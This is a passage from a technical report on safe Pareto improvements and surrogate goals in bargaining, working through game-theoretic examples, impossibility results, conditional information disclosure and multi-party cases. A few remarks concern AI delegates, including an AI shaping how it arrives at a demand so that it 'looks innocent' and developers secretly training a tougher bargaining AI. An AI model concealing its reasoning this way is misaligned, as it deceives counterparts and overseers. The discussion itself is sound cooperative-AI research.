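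DiGiovanni names Vojta Kovařík as one source of the idea of foreknowledge independence. In 2021, Kovařík objected that the usual framing of SPIs leaves out how the parties chose the default. An SPI works fully as intended if it arrives as a complete surprise after everyone has sent out their delegates. If people know about SPIs beforehand, they may choose different delegates or give them different instructions.

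Kovařík's main example is about a merchant who sends out a caravan and a bandit leader whose men ambush it. By default, the bandits are armed. If the caravan gives in, each side gets 3, and if it resists, each gets −2. Under the proposed SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as though they were armed. If it gives in, nothing gets trampled in a struggle, so each side gets 4. If it resists, the bandits get −1 and the merchant keeps goods worth 9. Whichever way the caravan responds, both sides do better than they would by default.

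Before the caravan leaves, the merchant chooses its instructions, and the bandit leader decides whether to use the SPI. The merchant's payoff comes first:

| | Bandits come armed | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits do better with the SPI whatever the caravan does. They get 4 instead of 3 if it gives in, and −1 instead of −2 if it resists. But once the caravan expects them to use the SPI, it gets 9 by resisting and only 4 by giving in. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the bandits use the SPI and the caravan resists. The bandits end up with −1, compared with 3 if nobody had thought of the SPI.

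As before, participation independence holds but foreknowledge independence does not. The merchant doesn't wait to see whether the bandits join, but a merchant who knew they would come armed would tell the caravan to give in. So the bandits have a good reason to join, but they are still worse off because the SPI exists.

Few readers will feel sorry for the bandits, who may give up robbery and take up farming, so Kovařík considers replacing them with rangers who keep the forest free of monsters. If the merchant stops paying the rangers, they leave. The monsters then make the route unprofitable, so the merchant stops trading. The merchant ends up with 0 and the rangers with 1, when each could have had 3.

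Nobody has to plan any of this. Kovařík describes many merchants and bandit groups who meet at random, with more successful strategies becoming more common. Bandits who use the SPI do better than those who don't, so it spreads. Once it is common, caravans that resist do better than those that give in. A merchant might keep hiring the guards who brought back the most goods, without noticing that the SPI made guards who resist profitable.

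The result depends on the wider setting. If the bandits can visibly commit beforehand to come armed, the merchant's best response is to give in, and the bandits get 3. They would therefore rather publicly reject the SPI, like B in the pie example. If the same merchant and bandits keep meeting indefinitely, they can sustain the better outcome, in which the bandits come unarmed and the merchant gives in, because the bandits can threaten to bring weapons again if the merchant starts to resist.

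One reply to Kovařík is that the merchant has promised too little. The merchant promised that the caravan would respond to unarmed bandits just as it responds to armed ones, and a caravan that resists both keeps this promise. The merchant should instead work out how often it would be best to resist if all bandits were armed, and promise to resist unarmed bandits exactly that often. The bandits should insist on this stronger promise, and with it the SPI leaves both sides better off. Kovařík agreed that the bandits should insist on it but couldn't see how a person would make such a promise. In a world where bandits had never come unarmed, trade and robbery might have developed so differently that it is unclear what this merchant would have done. Kovařík thought the promise might be more realistic for very advanced AIs.

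In the story about random meetings, the bandits can't tell merchants apart. Another reply is that if they could reliably recognise the merchants who keep the stronger promise, they could come unarmed for those merchants and armed for the rest. Merchants who keep the promise would then get 4 and the others at most 3, so keeping it would spread.

It may also matter how easily a party can choose a more aggressive delegate. A company might use the lawyer it always uses, and might not know which other lawyers are more aggressive. If it did suddenly switch law firms, its counterpart would notice. But these obstacles are weaker if the company can adjust its delegate privately, as it could with an AI that it trains itself.

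### Why compare with the default?

Oesterheld raises a different problem in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. As DiGiovanni describes it, Oesterheld asks why the parties would use an SPI that makes everyone better off than some particular default, when they might have a third option that is better for them than either the SPI or the default.

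In the delegation model, the guarantee covers only how Π(G′) compares with Π(G), not how it compares with Π(G*), where G* is some other game the parties could have given their delegates.

The business owner from the section on surrogate goals has such a third option. The agent gives in to threats 60 percent of the time. Giving in costs the business $80, and refusing costs it $300 if the rival runs negative ads but nothing if the rival burns money. Suppose the owner chose 60 percent as a compromise, because refusing more often would cause more damage but might discourage future threats. The owner now considers having the agent give in only 55 percent of the time.

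| | Average loss if the agent gives in 60% of the time | Average loss if it gives in 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Threats to run ads** | $168 | $179 |
| **Threats to burn money** | $48 | $44 |

Without a surrogate goal, refusing more often costs the owner an extra $11 per threat, which may outweigh the deterrent effect. With a surrogate goal, refusing more often saves $4 and also discourages threats. So the owner is tempted to both adopt the surrogate goal and refuse more often. The comparison between $168 and $48 gives the owner a reason to prefer the surrogate goal to the default, but not to keep the rate at 60 percent.

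The third option may fail if the rival anticipates it. If the agent gives in to threats to burn $100 only 55 percent of the time, the rival loses an average of $1 on each such threat. If the agent still gives in to threats of ads 60 percent of the time, the rival gains an average of $6 on each of those, so it goes back to threatening ads and the owner loses $168 again. This gives the owner a reason to keep the original rate, but only if rivals can tell what the rate is.

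DiGiovanni proposes answering Oesterheld by doing without a special default and looking for a change f that is an SPI on *any* set of programs, which the renegotiation results are meant to provide. Suppose Player 1 finds a third program that she prefers to her default. She can put that program inside a renegotiation program, and under the assumptions about beliefs, she expects to do at least as well as with the third program alone. So she has no reason to leave out renegotiation, whatever program she would otherwise have chosen.

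This gives her a good reason to renegotiate at all. But it doesn't determine which program she will put inside, so she can still choose a more demanding one because she expects to renegotiate. The argument also depends on the non-punishment assumptions, and the parties may still disagree about which improvement to propose.

### Choosing the goal before the demands

Oesterheld's post also discusses a solution called *decision factorization*, which splits the choice into steps. According to DiGiovanni, Oesterheld thinks that a party should adopt its surrogate goal before considering any other commitments.

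The order matters because it determines who sets the demands. Suppose the owner first gives the agent the surrogate goal and then lets it decide how often to give in. The agent minds $100 being burned as much as $105 of ads, so it counts each as a loss of $300. Whichever threat the rival makes, giving in 55 percent of the time instead of 60 raises the average loss, by the agent's count, from $168 to $179. The agent faces the same tradeoff the owner faced without a surrogate goal, so it should also settle on 60 percent.

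An owner who decides first knows that the rival will soon threaten only to burn money. That doesn't harm the business, so the owner chooses a lower rate and commits the agent to it. In DiGiovanni's terms, the agent with the surrogate goal has a stake in the threats it will receive, but an owner who sets the demands in advance does not.

The agent makes the decision with incentives like those the owner would have had, so nobody has to calculate what the owner would have done if surrogate goals didn't exist. This is why adopting a surrogate goal early may achieve foreknowledge independence without a promise about that hypothetical world.

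The approach has two weaknesses. An owner who can see both steps in advance may still prefer to take them together, so something has to make the owner follow the order, such as rivals who check it and won't switch threats unless the owner follows it. It is also hard to postpone *every* relevant decision until the agent has its new goal. Oesterheld describes a person who plans to hand their resources to an AI in twenty years. It would be a problem if, in the meantime, that person made many decisions differently because they knew they would use surrogate goals. They might, for instance, train the AI to be less accommodating or pick more quarrels with rivals. Together, such choices could have the same effect as a formal commitment to bargain harder.

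DiGiovanni says that surrogate goals "arguably" work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. This is more plausible if counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence. If participation independence is enough, a party could set its demands earlier, as long as they don't depend on whether its counterpart joins.

### When one party commits first

The renegotiation results assume that the parties commit independently. DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the core argument doesn't seem to need this assumption, but wants to check this more carefully because moving first changes the incentives.

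In Symmetric Chicken, a driver who moves first has a reason to avoid offering an unconditional fallback. Suppose Player 1 publicly commits to daring. Player 2 then gets 1 if he swerves and −9 if he dares, so he swerves and she gets 5. If she also promises a fallback that gives each player 1 if both dare, he gets 1 whatever he does. He no longer has a reason to swerve, and if he dares, she gets 1 instead of 5.

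She can avoid this by promising the fallback only if Player 2 would have Dared without it. If he sees her commitment in time, he swerves as before. But if he locked in his plan to Dare before her commitment reached him, the fallback saves them both from the crash. An SPI would help most in this second case, which is the one where two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent before either can verify what the other has done.

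To apply the condition, Player 1 has to determine whether the other driver Dared because he hadn't seen her commitment or because of the fallback. A reliable record of when he committed would be good evidence but not conclusive, because he might have rushed to commit in the expectation that drivers like her would offer a fallback.

DiGiovanni raises the more speculative possibility that advanced AIs could make their commitments depend on both a counterpart's commitment and the beliefs and decision theory that led to it. In the pie example, A's commitment contains only a demand for 60. If B could also see that A chose 60 because it expected B to join the SPI, B could refuse to join unless A went back to 50. But A might foresee this and try to arrive at its demand in a way that looks innocent.

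It may also be harder to give parties a reason to use SPIs once one of them has moved. If so, a party that waits too long could lose the chance, so DiGiovanni sees the timing of commitments as a possible priority. But a party that rushes to announce its demands may make a surrogate goal fail. A party can address both concerns by committing to the SPI early and leaving its demands until later.

### When nobody can check what would have happened

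Participation independence is a claim about what a party would have demanded if its counterpart had stayed out. In a program game, the counterpart can check this by reading the party's code, but in other settings it sees only the demand the party actually made. DiGiovanni notes that without precise verification, a party may worry that others will exploit its offer of a Pareto improvement.

How much doubt a party can tolerate depends on what it expects to gain. Suppose Player 2 plans to Dare and thinks that Player 1 would Dare with probability 1/6 by default. He considers an SPI that gives each driver a payoff of 1 after a clash, but fears that if he joins, she will Dare for certain.

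| Player 2's choice | Player 1 keeps her default plan | Player 1 always Dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 2.67 | (does not arise) |
| **Join** | 4.33 | 1.00 |

He gains 1.67 by joining if she is honest and loses 1.67 if she isn't, so he should join if he thinks the chance that she will exploit him is below one half. But if he plans to swerve, the SPI can't help him, because there will be no crash to replace. He gets 2.67 if she keeps her plan and 1 if she always Dares, so even a small suspicion would keep him out.

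With surrogate goals, an AI's counterparts might only need to verify the change to its goals. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether this could replace direct proof that the AI won't bargain more aggressively than it would have if its counterparts had opted out of SPIs. If it could, surrogate goals would work for parties that can inspect an AI's goals but can't reliably predict what it would do in situations that never occur. These parties would still have to confirm that the developers hadn't made the AI a tougher bargainer before handing over control, and inspecting its goals might not reveal that.

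## Does it work when parties hide or misstate what they would pay?

In most of the games so far, each party knew the other's payoffs, but real negotiators usually have to guess them. A buyer knows what a house is worth to her and the seller knows the lowest price he would accept, but each gains by misleading the other, so good deals fall through.

### How good deals are lost

Suppose a seller owns an object that a buyer may want. The buyer's value is the most she would pay, and the seller's cost is the least he would accept. The two numbers are independent, each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each party knows only its own. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a simple way to trade in which both parties submit sealed offers. If the buyer offers at least what the seller asks, they trade at the price halfway between the two offers.

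Suppose the buyer's value is 0.8 and she expects the seller to ask exactly his cost. If she offers her true value, she buys the object 80 percent of the time at an average price of 0.6, for an expected gain of 0.16. If she offers 0.53, she buys it only 53 percent of the time, but at an average price of 0.4, and her expected gain rises to 0.21. So she understates her value, and the seller has the same reason to overstate his cost.

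When both do this, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost s asks 2s/3 + 1/4. They trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks 0.52, so they miss a deal worth a combined 0.2 to them.

The buyer values the object more than the seller in half of all pairs. Of those pairs, 7/16 fail to trade, but they are the ones with the least to gain. Trade produces an average gain of 9/64 per pair out of a possible 1/6, which is 27/32, or about 84 percent.

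### Why better rules cannot fix it

We might hope that cleverer rules would rescue the remaining deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that none can, under these conditions:

- One buyer and one seller bargain over a single indivisible object.
- Each knows its own value but not the other's. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a known range.
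- The two ranges overlap, so the parties can't be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.
- Both care only about their average gain, measured in money.
- Either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining game has an equilibrium in which the parties trade exactly when the buyer values the object more.

The proof starts by replacing the bargaining game with a mediator. Each party privately tells the mediator its value, and the mediator works out what both would have done in a given equilibrium of the original game and carries out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by acting differently in the original game, which is impossible in an equilibrium. So for every equilibrium of every bargaining game, there is a mediator who produces the same results and gives neither party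 a reason to lie (the revelation principle).

Suppose such a mediator arranges every worthwhile trade in our example. A buyer with value b then trades with probability b. A buyer with a slightly higher value could also report b, and would gain as much as the first buyer plus the difference in their values each time she traded. To give her no reason to misreport, the mediator has to let a buyer's expected gain rise with her value at a rate of b. If a buyer with a value of 0 gains nothing, a buyer with value b must gain b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must also gain 1/6 on average. These gains total 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to add the other 1/6.

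Without that subsidy, Myerson and Satterthwaite show, no voluntary rules produce a higher average total than the equilibrium described above.

Fully efficient trade is sometimes possible even when the parties' values are private. If the buyer's value is always above 0.5 and the seller's cost is always below it, they can trade at 0.5. A fixed price can also work if only a few values are possible. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that what people would pay doesn't depend on how rich they are. They find that fully efficient trade is possible if people would pay more when richer and their preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites several results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

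### What a safe Pareto improvement can and cannot do

An SPI doesn't make the parties honest. An isomorphism SPI preserves their incentives, including any incentive to bluff. Its advantage is that nobody has to ask the parties what they expect to happen without a deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that drivers in Chicken have reason to answer that question falsely.

But if the theorem's conditions hold, an SPI can't make bargaining fully efficient. A token game or a round of renegotiation is still part of a bargaining game, and a mediator could imitate that game's equilibrium like any other. In our example, the equilibrium with the 1/4 gap already gives the highest average total. A strict SPI on it would raise that total, because it would make someone better off and nobody worse off. So no such SPI exists if the parties also reach an equilibrium in the new game.

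Suppose the parties open their envelopes and find that the buyer offered 0.48 and the seller asked for 0.52, so there is no trade. In this equilibrium, every value leads to a different offer, so they can work out that the buyer's value is 0.6 and the seller's cost is 0.4. Both would now agree to trade at 0.5. But if they had expected a chance to renegotiate, they would have had less to lose from a failed first round, and could have made tougher offers to disguise their values. The theorem implies that no rule for the second round solves this problem.

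Selling a security to an outside bettor doesn't solve the problem either. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the outsider must contribute at least 1/6 on average, even if the payment varies with the outcome. A bettor who correctly expects to break even contributes nothing on average.

Private information can also undermine the SPI itself, because the parties need to know their payoffs to preserve their incentives. In the altered game of Chicken that halves every payoff and adds 2.5, the drivers respond to a token clash by crashing with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerving. This is worth −2 to an ordinary driver, as intended. But a driver with an armoured truck gets 2 from a crash instead of −9, so a token clash is worth about 2.6 to her, not the 3.5 needed to preserve her incentives. Daring was always better for her in the original game, but now, if the other driver dares, she does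 better by swerving, which gives her 3. She may therefore decide to swerve, and if the other driver swerves too, she gets 4 instead of the 5 she would have got by default.

If the drivers can prove what they would have done by default, they can avoid this problem by promising to swerve if both would have Dared. Each then gets 3, which is more than either would get from a crash, with or without armour.

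### When failure destroys something

When a trade falls through, both parties keep what they had. They can do better only by trading, so they have to find out whether the buyer values the object more than the seller does and agree on a price. A destructive conflict is easier to improve on, because nearly every party prefers to avoid the destruction, whatever private value it places on what is at stake.

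To compare the two, suppose the object is a patent licence and failed talks always lead to a lawsuit that costs each party 0.1 and leaves the licence unsold. Both parties make more generous sealed offers because they want to avoid the lawsuit. In the corresponding equilibrium, the buyer offers 0.05 more than before and the seller asks 0.05 less, so they trade whenever her value exceeds his cost by at least 0.1.

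| | Pairs that trade | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed talks lead to a lawsuit** | 40.5% | 0.043 |
| **No lawsuits, and the parties adjust their offers** | 28.1% | 0.141 |
| **No lawsuits, but the parties keep their old offers** | 40.5% | 0.162 |
| **Every worthwhile trade takes place** | 50% | 0.167 |

Banning lawsuits more than triples the average gain, even if the parties respond by bargaining harder. The waste from missed trades is small by comparison.

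A simple ban isn't safe, though. A buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 would trade at 0.5 under the threat of a lawsuit, but not without it. To make the change an SPI, the parties would have to promise to keep their old offers.

Such a promise is hard to police when values are hidden. Suppose the buyer offers 0.48 after the ban. The seller can't tell from the offer whether her value is 0.6 and she has stopped worrying about lawsuits, or her value is 0.525 and she is keeping her promise to bid as though a lawsuit would follow.

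A destructive default also weakens the theorem's limit, because the parties can no longer walk away without losing anything. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, whose rules achieve efficient trade with no subsidy but may leave some people expecting a loss. In our example, the parties could in effect provide the missing 1/6 themselves by each paying in 1/12, or about 0.083. A buyer who places no value on the licence would expect to lose this amount, but she would lose 0.1 if a lawsuit were certain. With rules like these, every buyer and every seller would expect to do better than by bargaining under the threat of lawsuits, and every worthwhile trade would take place. This is not an SPI, because it improves only each party's average result, and because the parties can't design the payments without knowing how likely each value is.

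### When the threatener knows its own costs best

Threats raise a similar problem, because threateners often know better than their targets what they would lose by carrying out a threat. In Baumann's model, a target can give in and lose R, or refuse and risk harm T. If everyone knows that the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, the target can safely refuse. The threat works only because the target can't rule out that the threatener would gain by carrying it out, for instance by building a reputation. The target gives in if the chance that the threatener would gain, multiplied by T, is more than R. A target that would lose $80 by giving in and $300 from the threat should give in if it thinks that chance is above about 27 percent.

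Now suppose the target adopts a surrogate goal that everyone believes in. Let θ_O be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θ_S its payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. The threatener knows both and picks the threat with the higher payoff. The target knows only that both are drawn from normal distributions with standard deviation 1, θ_O with mean 0 and θ_S with mean μ. A higher μ makes the surrogate more attractive to threaten on average.

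The difference θ_S − θ_O has mean μ and standard deviation √2, so the chance that the surrogate attracts the threat is

P(θ_S > θ_O) = Φ(μ/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The surrogate also gives the threatener a cheaper threat, which strengthens its bargaining position. Under Nash's standard of fair division, the target concedes α(T − C)/2, where C is the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat and α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. Each unit by which the surrogate lowers C therefore costs the target α/2. The target's expected loss is α/2 times the average of θ_S − θ_O, counting it as zero when it is negative:

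μ(1 + erf(μ/2))/2 + e^(−μ²/4)/√π,

where erf is the error function, a standard function related to Φ.

| μ | Chance that the surrogate attracts the threat | Average saving for the threatener | Target's bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.28α |
| 2 | 92% | 2.05 | 1.03α |

The target loses some bargaining power even at μ = 0, where the surrogate is on average no more attractive than the original goal, because the threatener can choose whichever threat suits it better. Raising μ to 2 redirects most of the remaining threats but more than triples the loss.

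Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the target expects. If the threatener carries out its threat with probability p, the surrogate reduces the target's expected loss by pT times the chance that the surrogate attracts the threat. With α at 0.5, raising μ from 0 to 2 increases the target's net benefit from 0.86 to 1.33 if pT is 2, but turns a net benefit of 0.11 into a net loss of 0.05 if pT is 0.5. Baumann concludes that no surrogate goal may be worthwhile for some targets, but that avoiding very bad outcomes could still justify the drawbacks.

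The trade-off arises because the threatener has private information. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* notes that a tiny concession would be enough if the threatener had none. The post adds that the target has private information too, because it may know better than the threatener how bad the harm would be compared with giving in.

A well-chosen surrogate can reduce the trade-off. The example above treats θ_O and θ_S as independent, but they may be positively correlated, as when the same reputation is at stake in both threats. With a correlation of 0.9, the target can redirect 92 percent of threats with a μ of only about 0.63, and its bargaining loss falls from 1.03α to 0.32α. This supports Baumann's advice to pick a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten along with the original goal.

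### Haggling over the improvement itself

The parties may also hide what an SPI is worth to them. The SPI for Asymmetric Chicken benefits only Player 1, who gains 3 if the players would have crashed but nothing if she would have won. Suppose Player 2 wants a fee for his cooperation, and taking part requires some time and legal expense from him.

Player 1 is now a buyer and Player 2 is a seller. Only Player 1 knows how likely she thinks a crash is, so she has reason to say that she expects to win and that the SPI is worth little to her. Player 2 likewise has reason to exaggerate his expenses, which only he knows. If their private values meet the theorem's conditions, no method of bargaining over the fee can guarantee that they adopt the SPI whenever its value to her exceeds his expenses.

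The SPI selection problem has the same weakness, because a party that prefers one SPI can press for it by claiming to gain almost nothing from the alternative. The parties can see that an SPI is safe without revealing what they expect by default, but they may still argue about those expectations when they choose among several SPIs.

### Disclosing information on condition

The theorem assumes that a party can claim any value. If parties can prove their values instead, a buyer with a value of 0.6 can't pass for one with a value of 0.5. The option to prove a value can also expose parties that don't use it. For example, if strong countries show their armies to get better terms, others will conclude that a country that hides its army is weak.

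This fails if the proof reveals too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if Country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assess its army would discover where it is.

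Suppose the territory is worth 1, a war does 0.1 of damage to each country, and Country 2 wins with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.7 if strong. A weak Country 2 will accept a share of 0.2, but a strong one will accept no less than 0.6. If Country 1 thinks the chance of a strong army is one in four, it does best to offer 0.2, even though a strong Country 2 will then fight. That offer gives Country 1 0.65 on average, compared with 0.4 if it offers 0.6.

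A strong Country 2 could invite the inspectors and ask for 0.6 or more. But Country 1 could then attack Country 2's weak point. Without an inspection, Country 1 wouldn't risk this, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. If Country 2 would lose more from such an attack than it would gain from the better split, it prefers war to inspection.

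DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Country 2 commits to admitting the inspectors only if Country 1 has committed to leave the weak point alone and to offer a strong Country 2 a share of, for example, 0.7. If Country 2 is strong, it gets 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it would expect from war, and Country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2.

More generally, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that parties with such commitments can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient result from which each party expects at least as much as it could get if the others tried to punish it. Each party reveals its information only to those who have made the matching commitments. If one party deviates, the others pool their information and punish it without revealing anything to it. In our trading example, the buyer and seller could prove their values to each other and trade at the halfway price whenever the buyer's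 value is higher.

Conditional disclosure could help with SPIs that depend on the facts. For example, a country has reason to exaggerate its strength before a simulated war, and conditional inspection would let the other side check. The renegotiation results in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* assume that the parties know each other's payoffs, and disclosure might supply that knowledge. But disclosure doesn't determine which of the many efficient outcomes the parties should choose, so they can still disagree about the split.

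Conditional disclosure is also hard to implement, because if each party waits for the other to reveal its information first, neither ever does. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this with programs that check each other by simulation but, with a small probability ε, disclose and cooperate without checking. A shared random signal makes them all skip the check at the same time. Skipping the check makes the programs slightly exploitable. With ε at 1 percent, a party could gain up to about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game by deviating.

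Parties that read each other's code may also see the private information stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment. The copies would report only the actions and disclosures that each agent's commitments require, and the environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. They acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough for this, and they doubt that separately trained AI agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

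## What happens with many parties, outsiders and adversaries?

Almost every dispute so far in this report has had two parties, both of whom wanted to avoid the damage. Real disputes often have more parties, some of whom refuse to join an agreement. Real disputes also affect people who have no say in them, and sometimes a party wants to do harm.

### Which results hold for more than two parties

The definition of an SPI works for any number of parties, since it only requires that none of them does worse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's result that every strict SPI is either a simple SPI or an isomorphism SPI also holds for any number of parties, as does their condition for token games with payments. The linear programs that search for token SPIs with lotteries, burning or payments work for any number too.

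The exact conditions for plain tokens and for tokens with burning are proved only for two players. With two players, no SPI exists if the reduced game has two different efficient pairs, even with burning. This rule fails if we add a bystander, C, to Symmetric Chicken. C makes no decisions and gets −4 if the drivers crash and 2 otherwise.

The efficient payoffs are now (5, 1, 2), (3, 3, 2) and (1, 5, 2). They still fix all of the drivers' payoffs, but only one of C's. Suppose the drivers agree to toss a coin after a token clash. On heads they crash, and on tails both swerve and each burns 12. Each driver gets −9 either way, so their incentives don't change, but C's average payoff after a clash rises from −4 to −1. This is an SPI, although the drivers gain nothing from it and would probably want C to pay them. The condition for payments, which covers any number of players, also implies that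 an SPI exists here, because C gets 2 in every outcome with the highest total, never gets more, and sometimes gets less.

Finding an SPI can take much longer with more players. For pure token games, which use no lotteries, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's search method for n players picks at most n + 1 payoff combinations from the reduced game, enough to determine how every player's payoffs are rescaled. It then tries every way of replacing them with outcomes of the original game, and checks whether the same rescaling works for the rest. If the original game has |A| outcomes, there are up to |A|ⁿ⁺¹ replacements to try. With three actions per player, the numbers are:

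| Players | Outcomes | Replacements to try |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 729 |
| 3 | 27 | about 530,000 |
| 5 | 243 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |

For any fixed number of players, the computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. If we describe the game more compactly, for instance by listing only the nonzero payoffs, the problem becomes NP-hard.

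Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove this with a puzzle about colouring the points of a network. Each point represents a player, and each of the three colours represents a way to rescale that player's payoffs. If two points are linked, the available outcomes prevent the two players from having the same colour. Finding an SPI then means colouring the network so that no linked points match, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

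Token games with lotteries avoid this search, but their linear programs still need the payoff table. With 20 players and two actions each, that table lists more than a million outcomes.

### How one refusal can undo a joint scheme

The renegotiation results also extend to any number of parties. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* explains them for two players and proves the general versions in its appendices. The parties submit their programs independently, so each can treat all the others as a single counterpart. Under the same assumptions about beliefs, each party is still sure of at least its payoff in the Pareto meet minimum, which is the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome.

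This payoff can be very low when parties can gang up. Suppose any two of three countries could partition the third, and any better deal for the victim would leave the other two worse off. Partition is then efficient, so the theorem guarantees each country no more than it would get as the victim.

The scheme also needs everyone to take part. In the general version, a program compares proposals only if all the other programs renegotiate too, and it changes the outcome only if all the proposals match. Suppose three countries are heading for a war that gives each a payoff of −9, and two of them would accept a fallback that gives each country 1. If the third doesn't know about renegotiation, all three get −9. If ten parties each join independently with probability 90 percent, the chance that all of them join is only 35 percent.

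A party that knows its refusal would make the scheme fail can also demand a larger share for joining. If several parties do this, they face the SPI selection problem again, with more parties to satisfy.

The parties could instead let the scheme go ahead with whoever joins, as the Pareto mediator described earlier does. They then have to consider how those who stay out will react.

### When two parties sign and a third does not

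Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia, the two countries in the Demand Game, have a neighbour called Carolia that could invade both of them. Carolia gets a payoff of 0 if it does not invade, −2 if it invades armed neighbours and 3 if it invades unarmed ones. An invasion reduces each unarmed country's payoff by 4.

By default, Aliceland and Bobbesia both have militaries, whether or not they demand the desert, so Carolia stays at home. Under their SPI, both disarm. The table gives the payoffs of Aliceland and Bobbesia.

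| Default outcome | Default payoffs | With the SPI, if Carolia stays at home | With the SPI, if Carolia invades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | −2, −4 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | −4, −2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |

The proof for two countries compares the default payoffs with those in the next column, so it assumes that Carolia does the same thing before and after the agreement. But disarmament gives Carolia a reason to invade. If it invades, the SPI leaves both countries worse off in three of the four cases and no better off in the other.

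The guarantee for Aliceland and Bobbesia holds only if Carolia's action stays the same or changes in a way that doesn't hurt them. Keeping the same *program* isn't enough, because a program such as "invade if my neighbours are unarmed" leads to a different action once they disarm.

The remedy is to include Carolia as a player when testing the agreement, even if it signs nothing. Invading is then a dominated option for Carolia in the original game, but staying at home is dominated in the new one, so the proposed SPI fails the test. The two countries could instead keep their militaries and promise only to replace a war between themselves with a peaceful settlement, so that Carolia would still face two armies.

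Sauerberg and Oesterheld's analysis of commitments by a single party also covers the players who commit to nothing. In the complicated Temptation Game, for example, only Player 1 makes a commitment, but the proof takes Player 2's response into account. Such a commitment has to preserve the incentives of everyone except the party making it. The other players' old actions may match their new ones in several ways, which can give the committed party different payoffs. A commitment based on an isomorphism is therefore an SPI only if *every* such matching leaves nobody worse off. Deciding whether a game has an SPI based on one party's commitment is NP-hard, even with two players.

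### People outside the game

A Pareto improvement benefits the players in a game, but it may hurt everyone else. Suppose two firms sell the same product to 100 customers. Each unit costs 4 to make, and each firm can charge 8 or 10. Ninety customers value the product at 12, and the other ten value it at 9. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

If one firm charges 10, the other earns 400 by charging 8 and 270 by charging 10. If one firm charges 8, the other earns 200 by also charging 8 and nothing by charging 10. Charging 8 is therefore strictly dominant, as defecting is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A contract that commits both firms to charging 10 is a simple SPI for them.

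| | Each firm's profit | Total gain to customers |
|---|---|---|
| **Both charge 8** | 200 | 370 |
| **Both charge 10** | 270 | 180 |

The firms gain 140 between them and the customers lose 190. If we count the customers as players, the contract is no longer an SPI. In practice, competition law protects the customers, since courts in most countries refuse to enforce price-fixing contracts.

An SPI can also help outsiders. Civilians benefit when two governments replace a war with a simulated one, much as the bystander benefits from fewer crashes in Chicken. But the definition doesn't require outsiders to benefit, so someone has to check the effects on them separately.

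The guarantee also doesn't cover the outside bettor who buys a security from the players in Symmetric Chicken. At a price of 2/3, the bettor gains 23⅓ if there is a token clash and loses 2/3 otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld see no problem with this ordinary bet, because outside parties have no stake in the dispute and no control over its outcome. The bettor can also decline to buy, unlike the firms' customers, who can't opt out of the higher price.

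### Parties who want each other to lose

In a constant-sum game, the payoffs in every outcome add up to the same total. With two players, whatever one gains the other loses, so no change within the game can be an SPI. Burning can only lower the total, and payments only redistribute it. Selling a security doesn't help either, because it would never pay out.

In a constant-sum game with three players, two of them can both do better, but only at the third's expense. An agreement between those two could therefore look like an SPI if nobody counted the third player.

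Spite can rule out an SPI even when the game isn't constant-sum. Suppose Player 2 in Symmetric Chicken cares about u₂ − s·u₁, where u₁ and u₂ are the ordinary payoffs and s measures how much he wants Player 1 to lose. To him, a crash is worth −9 + 9s, and a fallback that gives each player 1 is worth 1 − s. Replacing the crash with the fallback therefore changes his payoff by

(1 − s) − (−9 + 9s) = 10(1 − s).

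He gains only if s is below 1. If s is above 1, he would rather crash.

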